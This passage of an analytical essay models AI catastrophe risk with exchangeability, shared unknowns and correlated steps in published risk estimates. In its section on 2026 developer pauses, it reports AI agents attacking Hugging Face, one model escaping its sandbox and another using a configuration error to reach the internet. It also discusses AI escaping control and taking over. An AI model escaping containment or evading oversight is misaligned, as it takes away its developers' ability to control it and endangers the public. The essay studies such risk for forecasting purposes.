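| Capability c | Failure rate if β = 0 | Failure rate if β = 2 | Safe trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 76 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 12% | 22 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 50% | 4 |
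| 3 | 1.8% | 88% | 2 |

The most informative trials are also the most dangerous if β is 2, so developers would prefer to learn from many trials at low capability. Seventy-six safe trials at c = 0.5 would lower the forecast for c = 3 from 45% to about 10%.

We can add the same slope to the model with world, developer, year and attempt terms. A slope that is equally likely to be 0 or 2 has a variance of 1, so at capability c it adds c² to the variance that all attempts share. For two attempts by different developers in different years, the correlation between their log-odds is 0.5 if both systems are at c = 0. It rises to (2 + 9)/(4 + 9), or 0.85, if both are at c = 3, and falls to 2/√(4 × 13), or 0.28, if one is at c = 0 and the other at c = 3. In this model, developers of very capable systems are more likely to fail together, but the record of weaker systems is less useful for predicting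 whether they will.

Many people who work on AI safety worry that the good behaviour of weak systems is weak evidence about strong ones. Anthropic's 2023 warning to that effect corresponds to a high β and a record made near c = 0. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a model's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour in other environments. The environment is then a known feature like c, and laboratory tests sample only part of its range.

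If developers raise capability in small steps, each system is only slightly more capable than those with a safe record. The table supports relying on that record if risk rises smoothly, as it does in the formula. But suppose systems behave well until they are able to escape human control, which happens at c = 2.5. Trials at c = 2 would then be as uninformative as trials at c = 0, and neither 76 nor 76,000 safe ones would change the forecast for c = 3. To tell a smooth rise from a sudden one before reaching c = 2.5, researchers would need another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how the systems work internally. Touzet and colleagues consider the results of research on these internal workings limited so far.

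## Why the theorem fails for a handful of interacting developers

The models with separate levels still treat a few developers as the first members of an infinite sequence. Suppose instead that only five companies will ever be able to build the most capable systems, and that they watch one another. Their outcomes can then follow patterns that no mixing distribution over a shared failure rate could produce.

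### Exactly one of two trials fails

Suppose two developers make one attempt each, and we know that exactly one will fail, with each equally likely to be the one. The attempts are exchangeable because failure-then-success and success-then-failure both have probability ½. In a 1977 article, Diaconis used a pair with these probabilities to show that de Finetti's theorem can fail for a finite sequence.

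Suppose the two trials shared an unknown rate θ and were independent once θ was fixed. The probability that both fail would be E(θ²), and the probability that neither fails would be E((1−θ)²). Both must equal 0, because exactly one trial fails. Since θ² is never negative, its average is 0 only if θ is certain to be 0. In the same way, the average of (1−θ)² is 0 only if θ is certain to be 1. No mixing distribution can meet both conditions.

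The covariance also rules out a mixture. In a mixture it equals Var(θ), which can't be negative, but here it is 0 − ½ × ½ = −¼, so the correlation is −1.

But a positive correlation doesn't guarantee that a mixture exists. Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, call non-negative covariance necessary but far from sufficient. For example, suppose that three developers deploy in a random order. With probability ½ the technology is sound and nobody fails. Otherwise the first two fail, and a regulator makes the third use a safe older design. Any one developer fails with probability 1/3, and any two both fail with probability 1/6, so the correlation is +0.25. But the three never all fail together. In a mixture, that would require E(θ³) = 0, so θ would be 0 and nobody could fail.

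### A race with one winner

Now let n developers race to build a system so valuable that whoever finishes first takes the whole market. For this example, record 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else. If we can't tell the developers apart, each wins with probability 1/n. Two of them never both win, so the covariance is 0 − 1/n². The variance of a single outcome is (1/n)(1 − 1/n) = (n−1)/n². Dividing gives

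ρ = −1/(n−1),

which is −0.25 for five developers.

The correlation ρ between exchangeable trials can't be lower than −1/(n−1), because the variance of their total, n·p(1−p) × (1 + (n−1)ρ), can't be negative. The correlation equals this limit only when the total is certain, as in a race with one winner. The limit rises towards 0 as n grows, so even a weak negative correlation restricts how many trials there can be. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, give the example of a correlation of −0.01, which is possible only with about a hundred trials or fewer.

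The race also can't be the start of a longer exchangeable list. Konstantopoulos and Yuan point out that if the total is fixed, we can't add even one more trial. Suppose a sixth developer joined and every group of five still had exactly one winner. If the six had only one winner, the other five would form a group with none, and if they had more, some group of five would contain at least two.

Treating the developers as independent with a common unknown rate is also a poor approximation. If each of five developers independently wins with probability θ, the probability that exactly one wins is 5θ(1−θ)⁴. This is highest at θ = 20%, where it is 0.41. A mixture averages this probability over values of θ, so it can't give more than 41% to exactly one developer winning, even though that outcome is certain here.

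The gap is wider when each outcome has more than two possible values. If we record each developer's finishing place, the five places always differ. Five independent draws from one distribution over the places would all differ with probability at most 5!/5⁵, or 3.8%. With seven developers and seven places, the probability is below 1%. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2026) uses this kind of example to show how far apart exchangeable and independent trials can be in a finite list.

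Statisticians have models for yes-or-no trials with negative dependence. Kadane recounts that Prentice showed in 1986 how to extend models based on the beta distribution to negative association. Statisticians had believed that these models could describe only positive association. Setting α = −1 and β = −4 gives the formulas for the race. No beta distribution has negative parameters, but these values give the correct correlation, 1/(1 + α + β) = −0.25.

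### What holds exactly, and what holds approximately

The urn step in the proof of de Finetti's theorem is exact for finite lists. Exchangeable beliefs about n trials are always a mixture of draws without replacement from urns, with one urn for each possible number of failures. For five developers there are six urns, and in the race all the weight is on the urn with one red marble.

Any six non-negative weights that add up to 1 are possible, but few such sets also correspond to a mixture of independent trials. Wood (1992), in *Binomial Mixtures and Finite Exchangeability*, calculated how probable this is when every set of weights is equally likely. The probability is 0.67 for two trials, 0.30 for three and 0.019 for five. Assuming a shared rate is therefore a much stronger assumption than exchangeability. These probabilities don't show that a shared rate is implausible for real developers,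 because nobody forms beliefs by picking weights at random.

A shared rate becomes a good approximation if the trials belong to a much longer exchangeable list. Diaconis and Freedman worked out how good in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). They measured the error by the variation distance, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, and so is never more than 2. If each trial has c possible outcomes, then for any k trials from an exchangeable list of n, some mixture of independent trials is within a distance of

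2ck/n.

For yes-or-no trials c is 2, and the bound is 4k/n. The table shows what this means for five developers.

| Length of the exchangeable list (n) | Bound for five of its trials |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

With five developers out of five, the bound is 4, which is useless because no distance can be that large. It falls to 0.01 only if the five are part of a list of 2,000. Diaconis and Freedman also proved a bound of k(k−1)/n for any number of possible outcomes, which gives the same values when k is 5. They showed by example that the rates k/n and k(k−1)/n cannot be improved.

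An error of 0.01 may still be too large for a catastrophe whose probability could be 0.001. Ye, Bergh and Datta (2026), in *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure*, prove a bound on the proportional error, which suits such cases better. For five yes-or-no trials out of 1,000, it guarantees a mixture that gives every event at least 99% of its true probability. The bound doesn't help with five out of five either.

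The formula in de Finetti's theorem still holds for a finite list if we allow negative weights. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proved this for yes-or-no trials in 1986, and Kerns and Székely extended it to outcomes of any kind. For Diaconis's pair, they put weight −½ on a rate of 0, 2 on a rate of ½ and −½ on a rate of 1. The probability that both trials fail is then 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0, and so is the probability that neither does. Bayes' rule still works. After one failure, the weights become 2 on a rate of ½ and −1 on a rate of 1, so the other trial fails with probability 2 × ½ − 1 = 0.

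But nobody can have a credence of −1, so these weights don't describe uncertainty about a fact. They also aren't unique, since Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2014) give two other sets of weights for the same pair in *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors*. Carelessly chosen negative weights may lead to negative probabilities for outcomes, and *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) gives this as the reason people don't use negative weights in practice.

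### Can five developers stand for an endless list?

According to Liggett, Steif and Tóth, a finite exchangeable list extends to an infinite one if and only if it is a mixture of independent trials. Since the two conditions are equivalent, we can't first check that the developers belong to an infinite list and then infer the mixture. We have to think about the developers themselves to judge whether either condition holds.

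The main argument for treating the five developers as part of a longer list is that one company's failure to align its system doesn't make the problem easier for the others, whereas drawing the only red marble from an urn makes every later draw white. If a sixth company with the same methods had found investors, it would have faced the same problem, and imagining it shouldn't change our forecast for the other five. The list doesn't have to be endless, since 2,000 imagined companies would make the theorem's error small.

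An analyst can avoid imaginary companies by starting from the possible states of the world. Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007), in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, propose dividing the context of a problem into "circumstances", partly as an alternative to infinite exchangeability. The easy and hard worlds could be two such circumstances. The mixture then holds even if there are only two trials, but the analyst has to justify independence within each world directly.

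Vovk cites Andrei Kolmogorov, who laid the modern foundations of probability theory and insisted that infinite sequences don't exist in experience. Someone who accepts the longer list could answer that the sequence is only a device for describing beliefs about the first five developers.

A more serious objection is that adding developers would change how the existing ones behave. The five compete for the same chips, researchers and customers. With 2,000 competitors, each might take more risks, or none might have enough money to build a dangerous system. The imagined list would then not contain our five developers as they actually are. I think this objection succeeds for the part of the risk that depends on competition, but the argument from technical difficulty holds for the rest.

 

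### When one developer's failure changes another's conduct

Developers can also react to each other's results. Suppose two developers from the running example deploy one after the other. If the first fails and people survive to learn from it, the second slows down or copies a safeguard, which divides its failure rate by some factor in either world. The correlations in the table are for someone who thinks either developer is equally likely to deploy first.

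| Later developer's reaction to a failure | Both fail | Later developer fails | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Divides its failure rate by 4 | 0.0325 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Divides its failure rate by 10 | 0.013 | 0.083 | −0.06 |
| Cancels its deployment | 0 | 0.07 | −0.16 |

The shared difficulty raises the correlation and the reaction lowers it. The two effects cancel when the later developer divides its failure rate by about six. The correlation is then zero even though the companies face the same difficulty and one reacts strongly to the other, so an analyst who saw only the correlation might miss both effects.

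The probability that neither developer fails is 0.73 in every row, because developers can't react to a failure before one happens. So the mixture still gives the right probability of avoiding failure. This is also true for five developers, even if the first failure kills everyone. The probability of no failure is 0.619, and the remaining 0.381 is the probability of exactly one failure, since nobody is left to make another attempt.

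Reactions to success do change the probability that nobody fails. If the later developer hurries after seeing a safe deployment, and this raises its failure rate to 10% in the easy world and 90% in the hard one, that probability drops from 0.73 to 0.69.

A success can also end the race. Suppose five developers try in turn until one succeeds, because the winner's system makes further attempts pointless. The expected number of failures is the sum of the probabilities that the first one, two, three, four and five trials all fail, which is 0.20 + 0.13 + 0.1025 + 0.0819 + 0.0655, or 0.58. If all five tried regardless, the expected number would be 1. Independent developers who each fail 20% of the time would have only 0.25 failures on average before the race ended, so the shared unknown more than doubles the number.

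Reactions also affect what prevention achieves. If an inspector stops the earlier developer from failing, the later one gets no warning, so in the second row of the table its risk is 20% instead of 10%. The expected number of failures still falls, from 0.30 to 0.20, but by less than someone who ignored the reaction would expect.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

Developers reacted in some of these ways in August and September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, OpenAI moved a quarter of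 its production engineers to security work around that time.

In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and that they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

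In a model with a single θ, the July attack is only evidence, and it raises the forecast for every later trial. But OpenAI also changed its security because of the attack, which should lower the risk of its own later trials. Its attempts before and after August are therefore not interchangeable, and the net effect on its risk depends on how well the repairs worked, which the mixing distribution doesn't include.

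OpenAI made its pledges in response to a rival. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would match the commitment. Amodei also wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Altman answered that companies need not wait for one, according to *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* in the Free Press Journal. He said that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run likely to make a model much more capable, and he hoped that other laboratories would build on the idea.

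Matching makes developers' outcomes more alike, whereas reactions to failure make them less alike. Suppose each of two developers has a 50% chance of making a great effort rather than an ordinary one, with the figures in the earlier table. Each then fails with probability 0.109, whether or not they match. If they choose separately, both fail with probability 0.037 and the correlation is 0.26. If one always matches the other, both fail with probability 0.065 and the correlation is 0.55. Matching reduces the risk only if it leads to more effort overall, as a pledge to be more careful might.

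A common θ could reproduce the probabilities in the matching example, because both developers always have the same rate. But that rate, like the one in Pólya's urn, would not be settled beforehand. It would depend on a choice Altman made in response to Amodei and on whether the companies kept their word. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they gave less access than Altman had promised.

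The evidence that companies react to a rival's failures is weaker. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents with its own models. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry in August to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Companies could slow down together because they were reacting to one another or because they shared a reason to. Siegler mentions one possible shared reason, a White House plan to vet the most capable models before their wide release.

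Companies also can't copy safeguards they don't know about. When Altman was asked in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and he thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing.

An analyst could model these reactions by forecasting one trial at a time, with each company's failure rate depending on the difficulty of alignment, earlier incidents and its rivals' promises. The model would need an estimate of how much one company's failure reduces another's risk. In the two-developer example, the size of that effect determined whether the correlation was 0.56 or −0.16, and two pauses and one matched pledge are far too few observations to estimate it.

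## Published AI risk calculations and the correlation between their steps

A shared unknown can also correlate the events within a single trial. Many published estimates of AI risk divide a catastrophe into a chain of events, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities. If one unknown fact makes several of the events more likely and the forecaster doesn't allow for it, the product can be too low by a factor of ten or more.

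### One fact behind several steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires two events, and we have equal credence that each event's probability is 0.1 or 0.9. If the two probabilities depend on unrelated facts, each event has an overall probability of 0.5, and both happen with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one fact settles both, the probabilities are either both 0.9 or both 0.1, and both events happen with probability

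½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41.

The covariance formula for two programming methods applies to any two uncertain probabilities x and y:

E(xy) = E(x) × E(y) + Cov(x, y).

In the example, the covariance is 0.16, the variance of the unknown probability. If the fact that makes one event likely makes the other unlikely, the covariance is negative and both happen with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

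The effect grows with the length of the chain. The table is for six events, each with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9.

| Number of steps that depend on the same fact | Probability that all six events happen |
|---|---|
| None | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.148 |
| 6 | 0.266 |

Multiplying is still correct if each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. In the two-event example, someone who learns that the first event happened should raise their credence in the high probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. The second event then has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the probability of both events is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, as before. A forecaster who reasons this way doesn't have to mention the shared fact.

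But this way of reasoning is hard to keep up. If one fact settles all six steps, the correct probabilities to multiply are 0.50, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. A person who considers each step on its own may answer 50% six times, making the product too low by a factor of 17.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Most of the detailed estimates start from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. He considered systems with advanced capabilities that can make plans and understand their strategic situation, and he asked how likely they were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His answer was the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

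1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, for example more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

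Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities and got about 5%. If the six had been equal, each would have been about 61%. He later raised his estimate to about 10%.

His formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The difficulty of alignment probably affects at least steps 3, 4 and 5, so anyone who fills in the numbers should make the later ones higher to account for the earlier steps having happened. One critic of such estimates doubted that people do this, saying that some give answers near 50% because anything else feels overconfident, and others don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

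In 2023 a group that worked through the six steps found step 4 hard to estimate because step 3 covers so many situations. For example, developers might already have aligned systems that help with defence, or an early accident might have led to a strong response. A misaligned system might improve too quickly for anyone to react, or every system might be misaligned while events unfold slowly. To give one probability for step 4, a person has to average over all these scenarios, then weight them differently for step 5.

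In step 3, the group took "alignment is hard" to mean that somebody, somewhere, has built a misaligned system. This can be true even if careful companies have aligned systems and only a reckless competitor does not. The probability of step 3 therefore also depends on how many developers there are and whether their failures are correlated, but the six steps include neither.

### Forty-two answers and 5,000 simulations

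In 2022 a health economist argued that people overestimate the risk from AI because they ignore their uncertainty about the individual steps. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His six questions resembled Carlsmith's but assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence, set no deadline, and excluded catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse of AI. He averaged the answers to each question, multiplied the six averages and got a risk of 18.7%.

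He then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe that seems likely to contain many. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers. A simulation could therefore combine one person's view of alignment with another person's view of whether we could stop a misaligned system. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more.

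His headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate this mean for n probabilities, we convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability.

He explained the drop by pointing out that a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that. This correctly explains why a typical product is low, but the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% also depends on how he drew the answers and which average he used. In reply to questions, he gave the figures needed to separate these two effects.

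| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn separately for each step | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Drawing the steps separately lowers the arithmetic mean by almost half and the geometric mean by about a third. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean lowers the result by a factor of six to eight, so most of the drop comes from the choice of average.

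The economist got the original 18.7% by first taking the geometric mean of the odds for each question and then multiplying the six results. Multiplying the six arithmetic means instead would have given 9.74%, which matches the arithmetic mean of the simulations apart from sampling error and some missing answers. They match because drawing the steps separately makes the covariances zero, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain each step is.

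Drawing the steps separately can have a much larger effect than it did in this survey. One reader imagined two people, one of whom gives 10% to each of six steps and the other 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing their answers separately for each step gives a mean of 2.6%. The reader thought that such people disagree because they have different pictures of the world, so if the pessimist is wrong about one step, we should trust the pessimist less about the others. In the simulation the six disagreements are unrelated, so the probability that one of the two is right about every step is only 1 in 32.

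The economist warned that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the first general AI is a simulation of a human brain, alignment might be easy because the system would have human values, so the answer to one question should affect the answer to another. He tried to build such links into the method and concluded that the task needed a better statistician than him. He also found more correlation between the survey answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment. He estimated that this might have lowered his result by about 50%, and thought an error of that size acceptable when the estimates differed by factors of ten or more.

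His check could show only whether people who are optimistic about one step are also optimistic about the next. It couldn't show whether one person's doubts about several steps come from a single fact, because each person gave only one number per question. Another critic compared two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks that our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks that we live either in an easy world, where the risk from alignment is 1%, or in a hard one, where it is 99%. The spread of opinion in a survey therefore need not match any respondent's mixing distribution.

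A few very low answers also had a large influence. When the economist left out the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Which average to bet on

Several critics argued that 1.6% was the wrong figure for a bet on whether a catastrophe will happen, since only the mean matters for one trial. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations, and these alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the mean. So if the simulations describe our credences, the overall probability of catastrophe can't be as low as 1.6%.

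One critic illustrated the point with two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal credence. We win only if both land heads, so our chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of these chances is 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a 9% chance. Suppose the bet pays $80 if we win and costs $20 if we lose. At 25%, the expected gain is 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = $5. Someone who used 9% would expect to lose $11 and so would turn down a good bet.

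The geometric mean of the odds is better suited to combining several people's forecasts of one event. Changing one forecast from 99% to 99.99% raises it substantially but barely changes the arithmetic mean. Jaime Sevilla, who worked on the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, recommends the geometric mean of the odds as the default for combining forecasters, but the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions exclude one another. The economist described his simulations as possible worlds, only one of which is ours, so the arithmetic mean is the better choice here by Sevilla's advice.

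The economist answered that he preferred the geometric mean only weakly and that choosing a single average was not his point. A shop shouldn't sell trousers to fit the average number of legs, 1.97. He also compared AI to a house whose risk of fire averages 10% a year. If a bad electrician wired it, the risk is 50%, and otherwise it is 1%. The average is 10% if the probability of a bad electrician is about 18%. At 50%, the owner should rewire the house or sell it, and at 1%, ordinary precautions are enough. Expensive insurance priced for a 10% risk suits neither case, and the best first step is to find out who did the wiring.

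He concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. In his simulations, one of the most useful things to learn was how likely people were to contain an AI that tried to take over. If that probability was about 60% or higher, the overall risk was usually low. If the steps shared an unknown, learning about containment would be even more useful, because it would also change our estimates of the other steps.

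This argument holds only if the high-risk and low-risk worlds correspond to something we can discover. A critic noted that anyone can split a 10% risk into equal chances of 9.9% and 10.1%, equal chances of 1% and 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%, all with the same mean. To decide what to do, we should split the risk by facts our actions can't change, then ask what each action would achieve in each case. In the house example, the electrician is such a fact. A simulation that takes step 3 from one respondent and step 5 from another doesn't show what fact, if any, would make its answer true.

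The distribution also matters if there is more than one developer, and the economist listed as a limitation that his model allows for only one general AI. In the earlier example, where the six steps all have probability 0.9 or all have probability 0.1, one developer causes a catastrophe with probability 0.27. If five developers each go through the six steps, and their outcomes are independent once the shared fact is known, the probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is 0.49. If their outcomes were fully independent, with a 27% risk each, it would be 0.79. These figures assume that every step happens separately for each developer. Some steps, such as whether powerful AI is feasible at all, have a single outcome for everyone, which would make the developers' outcomes even more strongly correlated.

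### A second layer of uncertainty for each step

In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) published an interactive version of Carlsmith's calculation. A user can enter six probabilities or choose those of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, whose median estimate of the risk was about 9%. The model can then replace each probability with a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred on the chosen estimate, with a width that matches the disagreement among the reviewers. The project calls this second layer of uncertainty "meta-uncertainty". It represents how far each probability might be from the truth or from other people's opinions.

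With all the reviewers included, the resulting distribution puts about a 10% chance on a risk above 17% and a 5% chance on a risk above 27%. With Carlsmith's estimates as the starting point, widening the second layer lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but lowers the mean only slightly. The mean falls because the model keeps the median of each step fixed instead of the mean.

The MTAIR researchers concluded that the apparent drop in risk is an illusion, and explained why the same method gives a real result for the Fermi paradox. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy contains 10 billion other civilizations or none. The average number is 5 billion, but the probability that we are alone is one half. The Fermi paradox is about that probability, which depends on the lower end of the distribution, and greater uncertainty makes very low numbers more likely. For AI risk, the relevant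 quantity is the mean of a probability, which doesn't fall when the uncertainty grows.

The illusion can also go the other way. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, has argued that AI will lead to disaster unless many things go right. Suppose that we survive only if six problems are all solved, and that each problem's probability of being solved is independently drawn as 0.1 or 0.9, with both equally likely. The median probability of survival is then 0.07%, so the median risk is 99.93%. If a catastrophe instead requires six things to go wrong, with the same uncertainty about each, the median risk is 0.07%. Uncertainty seems to raise the risk in the first case and lower it in the second, but the mean risks are 98.4% and 1.6%, the same as if every step had a probability of 50%.

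This stability of the mean depends on zero covariance between the steps. The MTAIR researchers wrote that the covariances are probably not zero, but their model draws the steps independently, so it has six separate second layers. The model could represent a shared unknown by adding one common term to the log-odds of every step, like the world term in the model of developers and years. Widening the distribution of that term would change the mean, as sharing one fact did in the example of six events.

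The model also lets users combine the six-step result with general arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of human extinction. A user can give Carlsmith's calculation three times the weight of these arguments. This is another mixture, over models instead of worlds. Unlike the six separate layers, the weights apply to whole estimates, so a user who distrusts the calculation discounts all its steps together.

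### Four layers of protection

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from the ways in which humanity might survive. They name four:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
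- People can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

They picture these as slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. An accident happens only if a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four layers' probabilities of failing, each given that the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

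Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that survival depends on how reliable the layers are and on whether they fail independently. They argue that each layer faces its own challenge. For example, a ban needs the whole world to agree, while alignment has to overcome conflicts between the goals of people and machines. But layers with different weaknesses can still fail together. If AI improves quickly, scientists may not meet a barrier, governments have less time to agree on a ban, and researchers have less time to work on alignment and oversight. If a shared factor like this were equally likely to make every layer's chance of failing 0.9 or 0.1, all four would fail with probability 0.33, compared with 0.0625 if each failed independently with probability 0.5.

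Grossi's reply, *What are the odds?* (2025), makes a similar point about overlapping layers. Some methods of oversight would use AI to watch other AI, which works only if the watching AI is aligned. Suppose oversight has a 50% chance of working and half of that comes from such methods. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of working, so the overall risk rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) Another way to stop dangerous systems is to ban research into powerful AI, which is unavailable once a ban has failed. If there are three equally likely kinds of oversight and only one is still available, the risk is 10.4%.

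Grossi accepts the formula. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne could reply that their 50% for oversight already assumes the other layers have failed. The disagreement is about whether 50% is a sensible number once those failures are assumed, which is the same issue as choosing between 0.5 and 0.82 in the two-event example. Grossi's own numbers depend on giving equal probabilities to possibilities that we can't tell apart, a principle he calls controversial.

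He also describes two kinds of uncertainty that the four layers leave out. The first is that there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If we add one layer for all of them and give it a 50% chance of holding, the risk halves to 3.1%. With four unknown layers, each with a 50% chance, it falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible way to choose a number, or even a range, for the unknown layers. The calculation also assumes that they fail independently of each other and of the known layers. If one fact gave all eight layers a failure probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal odds, the risk would be 22%.

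The second kind is uncertainty about the consequences of our own choices. Grossi suggests that nuclear power research slowed after accidents such as Chernobyl, leaving the world with older and less safe reactors than it might have had. Similarly, an attempt to ban powerful AI could cut off research funding and still fail. If someone then built a powerful system, oversight would rely on outdated methods. The system might also learn that people had tried to prevent its existence and regard them as a threat. Here the failure of one layer weakens another, just as a developer's reaction to a rival's accident can change the rival's risk. Learning more about the difficulty of alignment would not remove this kind of dependence.

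### The risk models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since modeled in more detail how harm would happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, summarizes several of these models. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a method that divides a scenario into how often someone attempts an attack, the probability that each step succeeds, and the size of the harm. They fit beta distributions to experts' estimates of the step probabilities and combine them by simulation. A companion paper applies the method to cyberattacks and estimates how much AI helps at each step.

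Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack needs both steps to succeed, each step's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and there are a hundred attacks. If the two abilities are unrelated, we should expect 25 attacks to succeed. If one underlying capability determines both, we should expect 41, but the actual number will be close to either 1 or 81.

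A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Estimating all these correlations could add more uncertainty than it removes, which Jackson and colleagues see as an argument for models with few parameters. Modelling a shared unknown takes fewer estimates. If ten yes-or-no steps all depend on one yes-or-no fact, an expert has to supply 21 numbers, namely the credence in the fact and two probabilities for each step. Separate correlations would require 55, the ten step probabilities plus 45 correlations. The model with a shared unknown is less flexible, but the expert has to say what the common fact is.

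A model of cyber risk from early 2026 can represent such facts. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each uncertain quantity to those that depend on it, and each quantity has a table of probabilities. A table can grow exponentially with the number of arrows pointing to its quantity, and experts have little data to fill it in. Because the arrows can't form a loop, the model also has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

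The workshop participants favoured using several models and comparing or averaging their results, as climate scientists do. Agreement between models built on different assumptions should raise our confidence in the result. But separately built models can share an error, as separately written programs can. If every model assumes that the steps are independent, agreement between the models is not evidence for or against that assumption.

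None of the models Jackson and colleagues describe includes several developers whose outcomes depend on one unknown. Their report mostly covers deliberate misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and addresses only part of the risk of losing control of AI. In the misuse scenarios, the natural repeated trials are attacks, not developers.

A Bayesian network for developers could be very small, with an arrow from the difficulty of alignment to each developer's outcome. For five developers and two levels of difficulty, it would need eleven probabilities, or only three if the developers were exchangeable. The running example is such a network, with probabilities 0.2, 0.05 and 0.80. To include reactions between developers, the network would have to order their attempts in time, so that an early failure could affect later attempts without creating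 a loop.

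## Where the distribution over the unknown comes from

The small network for five exchangeable developers needs only three numbers, but someone has to choose them, and choices that look equally reasonable can lead to very different forecasts.

### Same mean and correlation, different forecasts

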